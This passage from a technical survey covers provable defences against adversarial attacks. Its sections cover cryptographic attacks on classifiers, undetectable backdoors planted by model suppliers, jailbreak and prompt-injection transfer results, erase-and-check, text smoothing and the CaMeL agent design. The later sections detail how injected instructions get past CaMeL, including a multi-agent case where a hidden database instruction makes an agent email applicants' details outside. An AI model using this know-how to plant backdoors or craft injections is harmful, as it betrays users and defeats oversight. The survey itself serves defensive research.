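1. Learn the line from roughly 1/ε examples, to an error of about ε.
2. Pick random points close to that line, where a slightly misplaced line gives wrong labels.
3. Encrypt those points with the public key.
4. Mix them with about as many ordinary random points.

Nobody without the secret key can efficiently distinguish an encrypted borderline point from any other encrypted point, so the batch looks normal. If Bob's budget is below about 1/ε², he can learn the line only to an error of roughly 10ε². Alice's encrypted points all lie in a region of size about ε around the line, so he mislabels a fraction of about 10ε²/ε = 10ε of them. That is about 5ε of the whole batch, which is above the 2ε that the definition requires.

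The attack needs both ordinary and encrypted examples. Alice uses the ordinary ones to find the borderline points, and encryption keeps Bob from noticing that her points cluster around the line.

In the full proof, Alice needs 10³/ε^1.3 gates and fools every Bob with up to 1/(100ε²) gates at least 90% of the time. She needs fewer gates than Bob's limit only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. She sends 16/ε questions, so an error rate above 2ε always means more than 32 wrong answers, however many questions she sends. At ε = 10⁻⁸, that is more than 32 errors in 1.6 billion questions. The attack therefore fools every model within the gate limit only by multiplying a tiny error rate, while attacks on ordinary image classifiers can make them wrong on nearly every picture. A Bob whose gate count is a large enough multiple of 1/ε² could also locate the line well enough to resist.

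This task falls outside the three-way theorem, because each encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers and the theorem assumes a single correct label.

Głuch and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a transferable attack on any task yields a cryptographic primitive called an EFID pair. This is a pair of distributions that are efficient to sample and statistically far apart, but that no efficient test can distinguish. The distributions here are normal batches and Alice's batches. Bob cannot tell them apart, by the definition of the attack. But they must differ, because someone who knew the correct labels could train a model and find that it makes few errors on normal batches and many on Alice's.

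Ordinary EFID pairs are enough to build pseudorandom generators, which are enough for encryption. The same may not hold here, because sampling these batches requires examples from the task. Still, the converse suggests that strong transferable attacks exist only on tasks with some built-in cryptographic difficulty. This does not extend to the weak attacks that the three-way theorem allows. At those probabilities, the proof guarantees a statistical difference of at most about 6%, and a difference that small can be hidden without cryptography.

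### Guarantees through refusal

Some tasks allow a defence against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. The relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

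*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced Rejectron, an algorithm that a defender can use if the true rule belongs to a class of bounded VC dimension. Rejectron must be able to refuse some inputs, because nobody can reliably label an input unlike anything in the training data. It must also see the whole unlabelled test batch before deciding what to refuse. Otherwise, an attacker who found a single error could submit it repeatedly.

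Rejectron works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class for a rival that agrees with this classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch.
3. If there is such a rival, refuse every input on which the two disagree, then search again among the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no rival is left, and answer the remaining inputs.

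Each round refuses more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. The true rule is in the class and agrees with the classifier on every training example, so if the classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm refuses few honest inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples, none of which it refuses.

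With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, the error rate on the attacked batch and the refusal rate on honest inputs are both at most about

√(2d × log₂(2n) / n)

with high probability. For d = 3 and n = 100,000, this is 3.3%. The bound covers stickers, rotations and any other input, even if the attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning shrinks much faster, roughly as d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) here.

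Nothing limits how many attacked inputs the algorithm refuses. If an attacker alters 30% of a batch, the algorithm may refuse all the altered inputs. An attacker may therefore be able to force refusals, as with inference checks.

Głuch and colleagues turn Rejectron into an adversarial defence by raising the alarm when it refuses more than 2ε/3 of a batch. They assume the defender can efficiently find the best-fitting classifier in the class. That assumption excludes the encrypted task, because finding a rule that fits the encrypted examples would in effect mean breaking the encryption. The task's VC dimension is nevertheless modest, since a k-bit key gives at most 2ᵏ rules and a class of that size has VC dimension at most k.

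### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography can also help an attacker who supplies the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

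One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the original and altered models differ, even with full access to the altered model's weights.

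The supplier could hide the signature in the lowest bits of some of an image's pixel values. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so hiding it would change 512 values by at most 1/255 each, an ℓ2 change of at most 0.089. A buyer who tested the model with AutoAttack would find the same accuracy as the original model's, even though the supplier could change the label of every image with a change that small. Fine-tuning might not help either, because a supplier can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent never changes it.

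A buyer who inspects the code might still notice the signature checker. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and training data, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. The supplier runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. This construction applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features.

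Goldwasser and colleagues call such backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, because a backdoored model can look exactly like a robust one. A sound certifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the radius, even if a backdoor created that example. If a certifier regularly succeeded on honestly trained models of some kind, its failure on backdoored ones would reveal the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable to someone with the weights only where no efficient certifier works at that radius. Such backdoors do obstruct certification for those models, but they don't invalidate certificates that a buyer has already computed with a sound certifier.

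This gives certification a clear advantage over adversarial training when the supplier is untrusted. The buyer should run the certifier, or smooth the supplied classifier, instead of relying on the supplier's figures. Randomized smoothing is especially suitable because its proof holds for any base classifier, including a malicious one, and its noise would scramble a signature in the lowest bits. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar remedy but warn that it needs a known limit on how much the attacker changes the input. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise.

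*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original white-box proofs cover only single-layer random networks, and that extending them to arbitrary networks relies on a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), some newer constructions escape selected defences in tests but have no proof of white-box undetectability. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only choose labels for poisoned training data cannot get cryptographic protection for a backdoor. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used could rerun the training and learn the same trigger rule, though those examples may be difficult to get.

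*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, provided the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. When the compression is strong, even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, so a Lipschitz certificate offers no protection against it. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that anyone without the key can outperform one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, so planting it gives the supplier no special power.

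### What carries over to image classifiers

Parts of the theory describe real attacks better than norm balls do. Attackers have limited computation and can submit any picture, and a transfer attacker prepares the attack without seeing the target model.

The error thresholds fit less well. An adversarial defence with an ordinary error rate of ε may get 7ε of an attacked batch wrong without raising the alarm. If ε exceeds 1/7, or about 14%, every answer may be wrong, so a model with no alarm counts as a defence. Swin-L, the adversarially trained ImageNet model with about 80% clean accuracy, would trivially qualify if the definition were extended to many labels. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit would be 28% errors. Limiting the share of errors in a batch is also poorly suited to identity checks, where an attacker may need only one success.

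Refusal offers better error rates but needs an unrealistic amount of data. Suppose the VC dimension of a ResNet-50 equals its roughly 25 million parameters, which is probably too low. The bound above then reaches 10% only with about 190 billion labelled training images and as many test images, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million for training. The proof also assumes that some network of this kind labels every image correctly. If the best such network has a small error rate η, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η.

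Rejectron would also need an exact search for rival classifiers, but for neural networks developers have only gradient descent. If gradient descent misses a rival, the algorithm stops too early and the guarantee fails. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and the inputs it refused were mostly adversarial or capital letters, which it hadn't seen in training. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would work on photographs.

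The three-way theorem does not determine which of the three outcomes applies to photographs. The transfer attacks in earlier sections are not transferable attacks in the cryptographic sense, because adversarially trained models resist most of them and nobody has proved that the altered images are indistinguishable from normal ones. They seem to succeed because different models have aligned gradients, and this alignment does not depend on cryptographic hardness. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits in their game with neural networks and searching iteratively for good strategies. This might produce useful attacks and defences, but a defence found that way would have been tested only against the attacks tried during the search.

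## Provable defences for language models and agents

Companies now let language models read emails and web pages written by strangers, and give the models tools to send messages and make payments. Attackers therefore have good reason to look for text that makes a model misbehave, and they can develop it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model complies despite its safety training. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user.

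### Does adversarial text still transfer?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the search for such text with an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It uses a model's gradients to choose a string of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to append to a request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues report in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that suffixes of 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time on closed models such as GPT-3.5.

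Attacks written with GCG on small open models now rarely transfer to the leading closed ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to write injections for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They then tried the successful injections on seven other models. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, bank accounts and bookings. The table gives success rates in per cent.

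| Target | Injection written for one task | Injection written for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

GCG may be a weak attack on agents. When Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradients with random choices, it worked about as well. Another method has a language model write the injection and revise it after seeing the target's responses. This method succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5% on GPT-5. However, it needs query access to the target, and Hofer and colleagues did not test whether its injections transfer to other models.

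Attacks in ordinary language can transfer much better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations that had worked fully on the open-weight gpt-oss-120B and replayed them unchanged on closed models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the model it was developed against. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. They then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.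 Participants could reuse a trick on several models, which may inflate these rates. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that attacks transferred better in one direction than the other between two open models.

An attacker targeting an image classifier can download a well-defended surrogate. The best-defended language models are closed, so an attacker who uses only open models is at a disadvantage. This disadvantage disappears if the attacker queries a strong closed model and uses the results against other models.

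### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence, erase-and-check, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the source model. It needs a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a piece of text harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
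4. Reject the prompt if the filter called any version harmful.

Suppose an attacker appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request of 15 tokens. Once erase-and-check has deleted 20 tokens, the original request is left. If the filter catches that request, erase-and-check must reject the attacked version too, whichever model produced the suffix. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack.

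Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the job, caught all 120 harmful requests in its test. A 12-token GCG suffix reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero when the filter was used alone, but inside erase-and-check the same filter has a certified detection rate of 100% on those 120 requests.

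The same argument covers text inserted elsewhere in the prompt, as long as the defender tries every possible deletion. The table shows how many filter calls this takes for a 50-token prompt, including the attacker's text.

| What the attacker may add | Growth with prompt length n | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | none (d + 1 calls) | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | about n × d | 811 |
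| Up to 6 tokens, scattered | order of nᵈ | over 18 million |

Every extra call could mislabel a harmless prompt. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the false-alarm rate was about 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for DistilBERT. At the lower rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly reject 20,000. The test prompts were also fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written them and DistilBERT had been trained on others from the same source.

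The guarantee does not hold if the attacker replaces even one word of the original request, because deletion cannot then restore that request. The filter may still catch the reworded version, but the proof does not cover it. The guarantee also fails when the added text is longer than d tokens. Attacks in ordinary language can both reword the request and add more than d tokens, and they are the ones that transfer best to current models.

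### Smoothing for text

A defence that covers rewording must allow for replaced tokens. The Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing has no clear meaning for words from a fixed vocabulary, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, so text versions mask or replace random tokens or characters in each copy of the input.

Some of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an early method of this kind, changes random characters, and its proof assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack fails with at least a certain probability after k changes, and estimates that probability from known attacks. This assumption is more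 realistic, but an unknown attacker may use a method whose text still works after more changes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, restrict the attacker only in how many tokens it can replace. In one version, the defender makes copies of the request, masks each token with probability β, and runs a safety filter on each copy. If the attacker has replaced d tokens, a masked copy hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and those copies look the same as masked copies of the original request. In the worst case, the filter's decision changes on all the other copies, so the share it flags can fall by as much as 1 − βᵈ.

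With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the share of copies flagged as harmful could fall by 99 percentage points, so a request that was flagged on every copy might then be flagged on only 1%. The defender can therefore get a certificate only by rejecting a prompt when even a tiny share of its copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues set this threshold at about one copy in 22,000, after checking it against ordinary prompts. With a related method that swaps in random tokens, a GPT-4o filter then got an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, using a million noisy copies per prompt. In a test of representative settings, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero.

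Better mathematics would not strengthen the certificates much for short requests. Chen and colleagues judged by hand that changing about three well-chosen tokens was enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning from their test requests, and a filter would be wrong to flag a request after that. For longer prompts, the certificates fell much further short of this limit because random masking increasingly hides the words that make a request harmful.

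### Security by design: CaMeL

Filters for harmful requests are poorly suited to stopping prompt injection because a harmful instruction may be worded identically to a harmless one. An instruction to forward a file, for example, is harmless if the user gave it but harmful if a stranger hid it in a web page. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) therefore tracks where each piece of text came from instead of relying on its wording.

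Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, summarises them and emails the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the notes, which the privileged model never sees.
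3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records the origin of every value and checks the developer's security policies before each use of a tool.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email somebody else, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add an action. As with a certificate for images, the guarantee does not depend on the attacker's surrogate model, because the attacker's text never reaches the model that plans the actions.

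### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Other teams later found in tests that it reduced task performance considerably.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with several agents working together. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They switched off the security policies, so the drop comes from planning without seeing the data.

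Security policies further reduce the number of ordinary tasks that agents complete. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but each model completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Two rival systems, Progent and SecureClaw itself, each completed 59 ordinary tasks, but Progent let 24 attacks through and SecureClaw let 4 through. These reruns used adapted versions of CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* was promoting its own system, but the other two studies also found a large loss.

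Much of the difficulty comes from writing the program in advance. The privileged model has to write code that reads a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of every tool's output format. Other tasks, such as doing whatever a to-do list says, can't be planned at all because the actions are in the untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of such designs.

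### What still gets through

CaMeL does not protect against false information in untrusted text. If a web page gives a false price, the agent will pass it on. Policies can block some harmful uses of this data, such as emailing private information to an unauthorised person. But they are hard to write for agents that operate a computer by mouse because, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out, a click has no fixed meaning.

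Sometimes the user's task requires the agent to trust a document. Garby and colleagues describe a task in which the agent reads a file and makes the payment it asks for. An attacker who changes the file can change the payment, and information about where the text came from doesn't show whether the file was changed. In another task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. With the policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could use any of the tools to carry out whatever the file said, so the attacker could choose the agent's actions.

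Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. This is hard to exploit because the attacker doesn't write the program, but it contradicts the guarantee.

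Guarantees for single agents also do not necessarily extend to systems that combine them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details from a database. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the one coordinating the work both handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treats requests as trusted, and that agent emailed the details to the outside address.

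### Successors to CaMeL

Multi-CaMeL, from the same paper, fixes this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. This reduced average task completion by a further 3.2 points. *SPA* (2026) deals with a similar problem that arises when an agent stores untrusted data during one request and uses it in a later one. It keeps the labels attached to the stored data and hides the contents from the planner.

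Garby and colleagues replaced CaMeL's restricted Python with a small programming language for tracking information. They proved in Lean that if a program never overrides the labels on its data, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes at run time. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

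Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It could complete that many tasks because its programs can explicitly declare an untrusted value trustworthy. Both successful attacks occurred in the payment task, where the program had declared the altered file trustworthy. Without that option, the attack failed, but the agent also failed some legitimate tasks. The proof makes each exception visible in the program, but somebody still has to decide which exceptions are safe.

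### Comparison with training

Adversarial training exposes a language model to hostile prompts and rewards safe responses. Chen and colleagues tested PAT, a defence they class as adversarial training, which tunes a fixed piece of protective text instead of the model's parameters. Three open models with PAT refused 82% to 100% of harmful requests when the attacks were made using the same models without PAT. They refused 0% to 2% when the attack took PAT into account. The test used only 50 requests and counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, but image classifiers trained on attacks from public models show the same pattern.

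Developers of closed models don't publish enough about their training to isolate the effect of adversarial examples, so the results show only the effect of their training as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 injection attempts per model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
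| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 but made no difference for GPT-5.5, which had already resisted every attack without it. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore reduce the number of tasks completed, with no measured security benefit on this test. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect its limited ability, since it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

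The case for CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks that the test doesn't contain. The test's injections were fixed in advance, and people who adapt their attacks succeed more often. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, about 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the successes kept coming at a steady rate. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The competition gave attackers more information than they would usually have, so the real figure may be lower. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted most automated jailbreaks but still failed under sustained attack, and that newer versions were not always more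 robust.

Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that agents need defences in the system's design as well as in the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to be reliable against powerful attackers. That argument is persuasive for an agent that can move money, provided the developer can plan the agent's tasks in advance.

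System design can't fully replace training. The quarantined model still reads hostile text, and only its own robustness prevents that text from distorting its summaries. CaMeL also treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. Developers still depend mainly on training to prevent jailbreaks. Erase-and-check can add a guarantee, but only against short additions to requests that its filter already recognises as harmful.
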